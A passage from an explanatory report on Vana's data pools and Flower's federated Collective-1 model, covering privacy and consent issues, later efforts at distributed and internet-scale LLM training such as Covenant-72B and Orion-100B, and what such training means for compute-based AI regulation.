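The privacy parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, ε = 0.1 means one person's data can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely, while ε = 8 allows it to become up to almost 3,000 times as likely. Stronger protection needs more noise, which makes the model worse unless the developer uses more data and computing. Flower could have added noise to each DAO's update as a whole, but with only a few DAOs, enough noise to hide any one of them would have overwhelmed what the model learned. Protecting individuals more efficiently would require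 tracking which text came from whom and limiting each person's influence within the pool.

TEEs protect the data from the people who run the computers, provided that the hardware has no flaws. But Vana points out that the model an approved job returns may still reveal the data used to train it unless the job applies protections such as differential privacy. Neither company has published which of these defenses, if any, Flower used for Collective-1.

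### The other people in the conversation

A private message has at least two parties, and usually only one of them has joined Vana. A Telegram export can include everything the other people in a chat wrote. Winn reports that the data Reddit users contributed for an earlier Vana model included messages as well as posts and comments. The Reddit DAO's ownership check showed that a contributor controlled an account, but not that everyone who had exchanged messages with that account agreed to share them. A DAO could delete the other side of each conversation, but that would remove much of what makes conversations useful for training. Removing names is easier, though friends or colleagues may still recognize what a message describes.

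Kazlauskas argues that a platform doesn't own its users' data, just as a parking lot doesn't own the cars in it. The EU's GDPR and California's CCPA give people rights to obtain and delete their personal data but don't make it their property. Vana therefore overstated the laws when it wrote in November 2024 that they "already guarantee users' legal ownership of their data". Under the GDPR, people's right to take their data elsewhere also can't be used in a way that harms the rights of others, and several people have rights in the text of a shared conversation.

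Reddit objected soon after the DAO opened. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that Reddit had banned Vana's DAO discussion forum and accused Vana of "exploiting" an export system that existed to comply with privacy law. Reddit stressed that the exports contain non-public personal data. Vana (2024) argued in a summary of its whitepaper that anyone can start a pool without a platform's approval because the law entitles users to their exports. Reddit had a commercial reason to object because it was selling access to user posts itself, but its concern about non-public data is still reasonable.

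Platforms can also let users export less data. Battelle (2026) reports in *Whose Data Is It, Anyway?* that LinkedIn stopped letting users download their connections' email addresses, job titles and employers in December 2026. LinkedIn said it did this to protect those connections from spam and the sale of their data. Battelle notes that the change also keeps people coming back to LinkedIn.

### Vana after Collective-1

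Vana has since shifted its focus from pooling data for training to letting individuals move their own data between services. In September 2025 it released an app that collects a person's data from sites such as Spotify and Netflix. A year later it completed the Vega upgrade, which rebuilt the network around permissions that users can grant and revoke. An app can now query how someone slept last week and receive a single number instead of the full sleep records.

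By October 2026, Vana called itself "an open network for data portability". Its style guide specified "data portability" instead of "user-owned", the phrase Vana had used to introduce Collective-1, and "Data Collective" instead of "DataDAO". Its blog index lists dozens of posts after the announcement of 26 March 2025, but none with Collective-1 in the title. But Vana still lists the Reddit DAO among its apps, and its November 2026 documentation still gives model training as a use for pooled data.

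When Vana announced Collective-1, it had over a million users and aimed to increase participation tenfold by the end of 2025, but in October 2026 it reported only 1.5 million users. They can now withdraw an app's permission to read their data at any time, but doing so doesn't remove a message from a model that has already trained on it. The developer would have to retrain the model without the message or use "unlearning" methods, which try to remove its influence but can leave traces.

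## How far has the approach scaled since, and what do experts doubt?

In April 2025 Lane told Wired that Flower was partway through training a 30-billion-parameter model on conventional data. Flower planned to train a 100-billion-parameter model later that year, and also to train on images and audio. Lane conceded that distributed training is slower than conventional training but argued that it scales more flexibly, because a developer can add hardware to a run as it becomes available.

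CSET's Helen Toner told Wired that the approach could matter for AI competition and governance. She expected it to keep trailing the most capable models, though she thought it might work as a "fast follower".

### The two larger models

There is no public evidence that Flower finished either model. The largest run that Sani and colleagues described in May 2025 had 13 billion parameters, and they showed only its first 16 rounds. They did not mention a 30-billion-parameter model, and they listed federated training above 100 billion parameters as an open question. In the 13-billion run, Photon processed text more than twice as fast as conventional training over links of about 3 gigabits a second.

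Scaling from 30 to 100 billion parameters would also have required more hardware at each site. One server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has enough memory for the smaller model, but the larger one would have needed at least three such servers.

In its documentation, Flower Labs calls its latest model, *Endeavor*, the second in its program, after Lizzy 7B. This count implies that Flower has not released a model with 30 or 100 billion parameters. But the count also omits Collective-1 and Flower's earlier research models, so the company could have finished a larger model without releasing it.

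### Lizzy and Endeavor

Flower released Lizzy 7B in April 2026. Anyone can download it, but its training is only partly documented. Flower Labs wrote in *Lizzy-7B* that the model "leverages knowledge" from years of research into distributed training, but Flower's researchers could have used that knowledge to train a model in a single data center too. The model card, Flower Labs' *Lizzy 7B*, lists pre-training on public text followed by three stages of refinement, but doesn't give the locations or number of training sites.

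Summify's *AI Dev 26 x SF* makes the most direct claim, that Flower trained Lizzy with its decentralized pipeline, SuperGrid Frontier. It is a weak source because it is a machine-written summary of a 2026 talk by Beutel. Even if the summary is accurate, it leaves unclear how many sites took part and whether they did the pre-training or only a later stage.

Lizzy also builds on Olmo, a family of models that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes along with their data and code. Flower thanked the Olmo team, among others, for "foundational contributions on which we have built". Strikesure5555, an outside developer who adapted Lizzy for other software, reported in *Lizzy 7B mlx 8bit* that its architecture is close to that of Olmo 3. Flower could have copied the design and trained the parameters itself, or started from Olmo's trained parameters, in which case the Allen Institute would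 have done most of the pre-training. Both models are open-weight, so outsiders could look for signs of this by comparing their parameters.

Flower's published comparisons are between Lizzy and two European models, EuroLLM 9B and Apertus 8B. They don't include Olmo, so they don't help here. Lizzy scored 67.9% on MMLU, ahead of both European models. On Flower's own three tests of "Britishness", it came first on two and last on the third, a multiple-choice quiz.

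Endeavor 1.0 followed four months after Lizzy, and version 1.1 is now the latest release. Flower reports that Endeavor 1.1 scored 94.4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Flower took the competitors' scores from other organizations that had used different test setups, and it advises readers to treat the comparison as indicative. Some of the tests are also too easy to separate these models, such as the AIME 2026 mathematics exam, on which all three scored 99.9%.

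These scores are not evidence for distributed pre-training. Flower Labs built Endeavor on unnamed "leading open-weight models", so other developers had already paid for most of the basic training. Flower then added further pre-training, refinement and the software around the model. This was a reasonable choice for a company that had raised a little over £23 million, according to Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic*. But Flower has not published Endeavor's parameter count or where the additional training took place, and customers have to request access.

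### The 70-billion-parameter project

Summify's summary of Beutel's talk also mentions a 70-billion-parameter model that Flower was training with a partner of the US Department of Energy. The best match is a project at Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the department's three nuclear weapons laboratories. The size fits and Flower was involved, but the summary doesn't name the laboratories.

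If this is the right project, it is much smaller than "training a 70-billion-parameter model" suggests. Carlson (2026) explained in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* that the laboratories started from Meta's finished Llama 3.1 models and continued their training. In the main test, they trained twice on about 2 billion tokens of recent scientific papers, split among the laboratories. Meta had used around 15 trillion tokens to train the original models.

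By August 2026 the laboratories had finished federated training of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and were still training the 70-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter run took 28 hours, compared with 45 hours for one laboratory training on all the papers. Carlson reported these times but did not report how the models compared in quality.

The project also used a competitor's software, Nvidia's FLARE, as its "main workhorse". Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) had already named FLARE as the software behind the first prototype. The team was still evaluating Flower and found its communication "somewhat slow", but Carlson credited Flower, Nvidia and Argonne National Laboratory with helping to reduce memory use.

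The laboratories have a strong reason to use federated learning, since much of their data is classified or otherwise hard to share. Their leaders signed an agreement that let the laboratories exchange model weights. Carlson's team found that keeping a server and three sites synchronized caused failures in large runs, even though the sites were inactive most of the time.

### What others have trained over the internet

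Other groups have trained larger models over the internet than any that Flower has documented. Parameter counts alone are a poor way to compare them, because a developer can build a huge model and barely train it. A standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The table applies it to four internet-trained models and, for comparison, to Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster.

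| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | None found |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

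Training Collective-1 from scratch on 140 billion tokens, the rule-of-thumb amount for a model its size, would have taken Flower about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Training Covenant-72B took about 80 times as many.

The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with a version of DiLoCo on up to 112 GPUs. Nous Research, another startup, began training a model called Consilience. The Consilience checkpoint in the table had used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did no better than guessing on MMLU.

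Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the approach can produce a useful model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join through Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards people for contributing computing power. Each participant trained for 30 steps between exchanges. The software then divided the changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 and sent only 64 from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a reduction of about 146 times, and the data sent for the whole model from 288 gigabytes per round to roughly 2. Each participant carried most of its unsent changes over to the next round.

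When strangers can take part, some may send useless updates to collect the reward. A validator applied a sample of the updates to the model and measured whether its errors fell. It gave a negative score to participants whose updates helped more with random text than with their assigned training text, a likely sign of copying.

The finished model scored slightly above Llama 2 70B on MMLU with a little over half the compute. This doesn't mean that internet training is more efficient, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Lidin and colleagues had newer data, including higher-quality text and examples of instructions in a final stage. They acknowledged that the comparison was not fully controlled. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

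Covenant-72B was the largest completed run of its kind when it appeared in March 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans in April for a much larger model on the same network, so Covenant-72B may no longer be the largest.

Orion-100B has more parameters, but it was a test of the system and not a finished model. Cruz reported in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days because of the cost. The usual rule of thumb suggests training a model of this size on 2 trillion tokens, which would have taken seven years at the run's speed of roughly 9,000 tokens a second.

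Orion does reduce the memory each participant needs, though. Macrocosmos split each copy of the model among 16 GPUs in different places, so a participant needed only one 80-gigabyte GPU. The GPUs had to pass intermediate results to each other throughout every step, but compression shrank each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. The system trained at about 65% of the speed of the same hardware in one place.

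Cruz calculated that 16 of Orion's A100 chips cost $20 an hour to rent, compared with $50 for the eight newer Nvidia B200s that each Covenant participant needed. But by Nvidia's specifications, a B200 has about seven times the peak speed of an A100, so Covenant's hardware was cheaper per unit of computing, even though Orion was cheaper to join.

### When the sites are not alike

Covenant's participants all trained on text from a shared public collection. Project Tapestry is closer to the original idea behind Collective-1, in which separate owners keep their data and train a model together. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition, runs the project with Yann LeCun as chief science advisor and Flower Labs as a member. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* presents the first results, from September 2026, when four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models by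 exchanging only weights.

The Indian site had more GPUs and a faster network than its Australian partner. It finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of the partner's updates, so its model had little chance to learn from the other site's training. Photon's standard method avoids this by waiting for the slowest site.

Tapestry also found that halving the number of merges, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. Google's DiLoCo experiments had lost little quality even when exchanges were much rarer. The two projects may have measured the loss differently, and Google's workers were much more alike than institutions on different continents. Still, a developer can't assume that exchanging every 500 steps, as Google did, will suit a group of hospitals or data DAOs.

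Tapestry's sites kept training when a partner disconnected, which supports Lane's point about flexibility. The AI Alliance plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It has scheduled a frontier-scale attempt for summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the money, data and computing power.

### Catching up with the frontier

The research group Epoch AI examined more than 100 papers to estimate how far decentralized training could scale. Its report, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), concludes that bandwidth probably won't be the main obstacle, because developers can still combine several ways of reducing traffic. Getting enough chips is harder. The largest completed decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4.

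That gap was shrinking, because compute for decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that closing the gap would take five and a half years if both trends continued, and it doubted that decentralized projects could gather frontier amounts of compute before 2030.

Two precedents indicate how large decentralized training runs could become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what the leading models of 2024 needed. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same investment in AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. The Bitcoin comparison is generous, because people bought that equipment to earn money directly,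 and a decentralized AI network would need to pay its participants similarly well.

More sites also make training less efficient. Epoch AI calculated from Google's results that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute. By extrapolation, a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a conventional run to produce an equally good model.

So far, the evidence fits Toner's assessment well, although "fast" may overstate the pace. Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 on MMLU more than two and a half years after Meta released that model. Prime Intellect, one of the best-known groups in the field, built its larger INTELLECT-3 by refining an existing model on a conventional cluster.

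Lane was right that distributed training can be flexible. Participants joined and left the Covenant run freely, and the system kept spare participants ready to replace dropouts. But the supply of hardware was less predictable than in a company's own data center, where developers can plan around a known number of chips. When fewer people took part than expected, Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the training schedule.

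### Rules that rely on large data centers

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that governments can find the biggest training runs because those runs take place in a few enormous data centers. Epoch AI warned that this assumption could fail if developers were able to train equally capable models on thousands of scattered machines. Even distributed projects that don't reach the frontier limit what data-center rules can control, and they limit it more as they grow.

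Distributed training could make large runs harder to detect. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times the compute of Covenant-72B. An Nvidia H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a 100-day run at that threshold would need roughly 2,900 of them. These chips would be fairly easy to notice in one building, but they would look like ordinary business servers if split among 360 sites with eight chips each.

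However, spreading chips out doesn't reduce the number someone has to obtain, and Photon's 7-billion-parameter test suggests that it can nearly double the computing required. A run with 1,000 times Covenant's compute, around the frontier of 2025, would need almost 140,000 H100s for 100 days even with no loss of efficiency. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips wherever the buyer puts them, so distributed training should weaken them less than it weakens rules that depend on finding large buildings.

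Distributed training could still weaken export controls slightly. A few dozen smuggled or rented chips are too few to be of much use for training a large model, but they become more useful if their owner can combine them with chips in other countries. Older chips could also stay useful for longer, as Orion's run on A100s suggests. Epoch AI estimated that even the largest data centers each held less than 2% of the world's AI computing power, so much of the hardware is already spread out, though most of its owners have other uses for it.

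Regulators can also place duties on the developer instead of monitoring the hardware. This would have been possible with Covenant-72B, because a known company designed the run, published the results and coordinated the participants on a public blockchain. The participants' updates also passed through storage at a single provider, Cloudflare. A group that wanted to avoid attention could use private servers and release the weights anonymously, and a regulator could not recall them after that.
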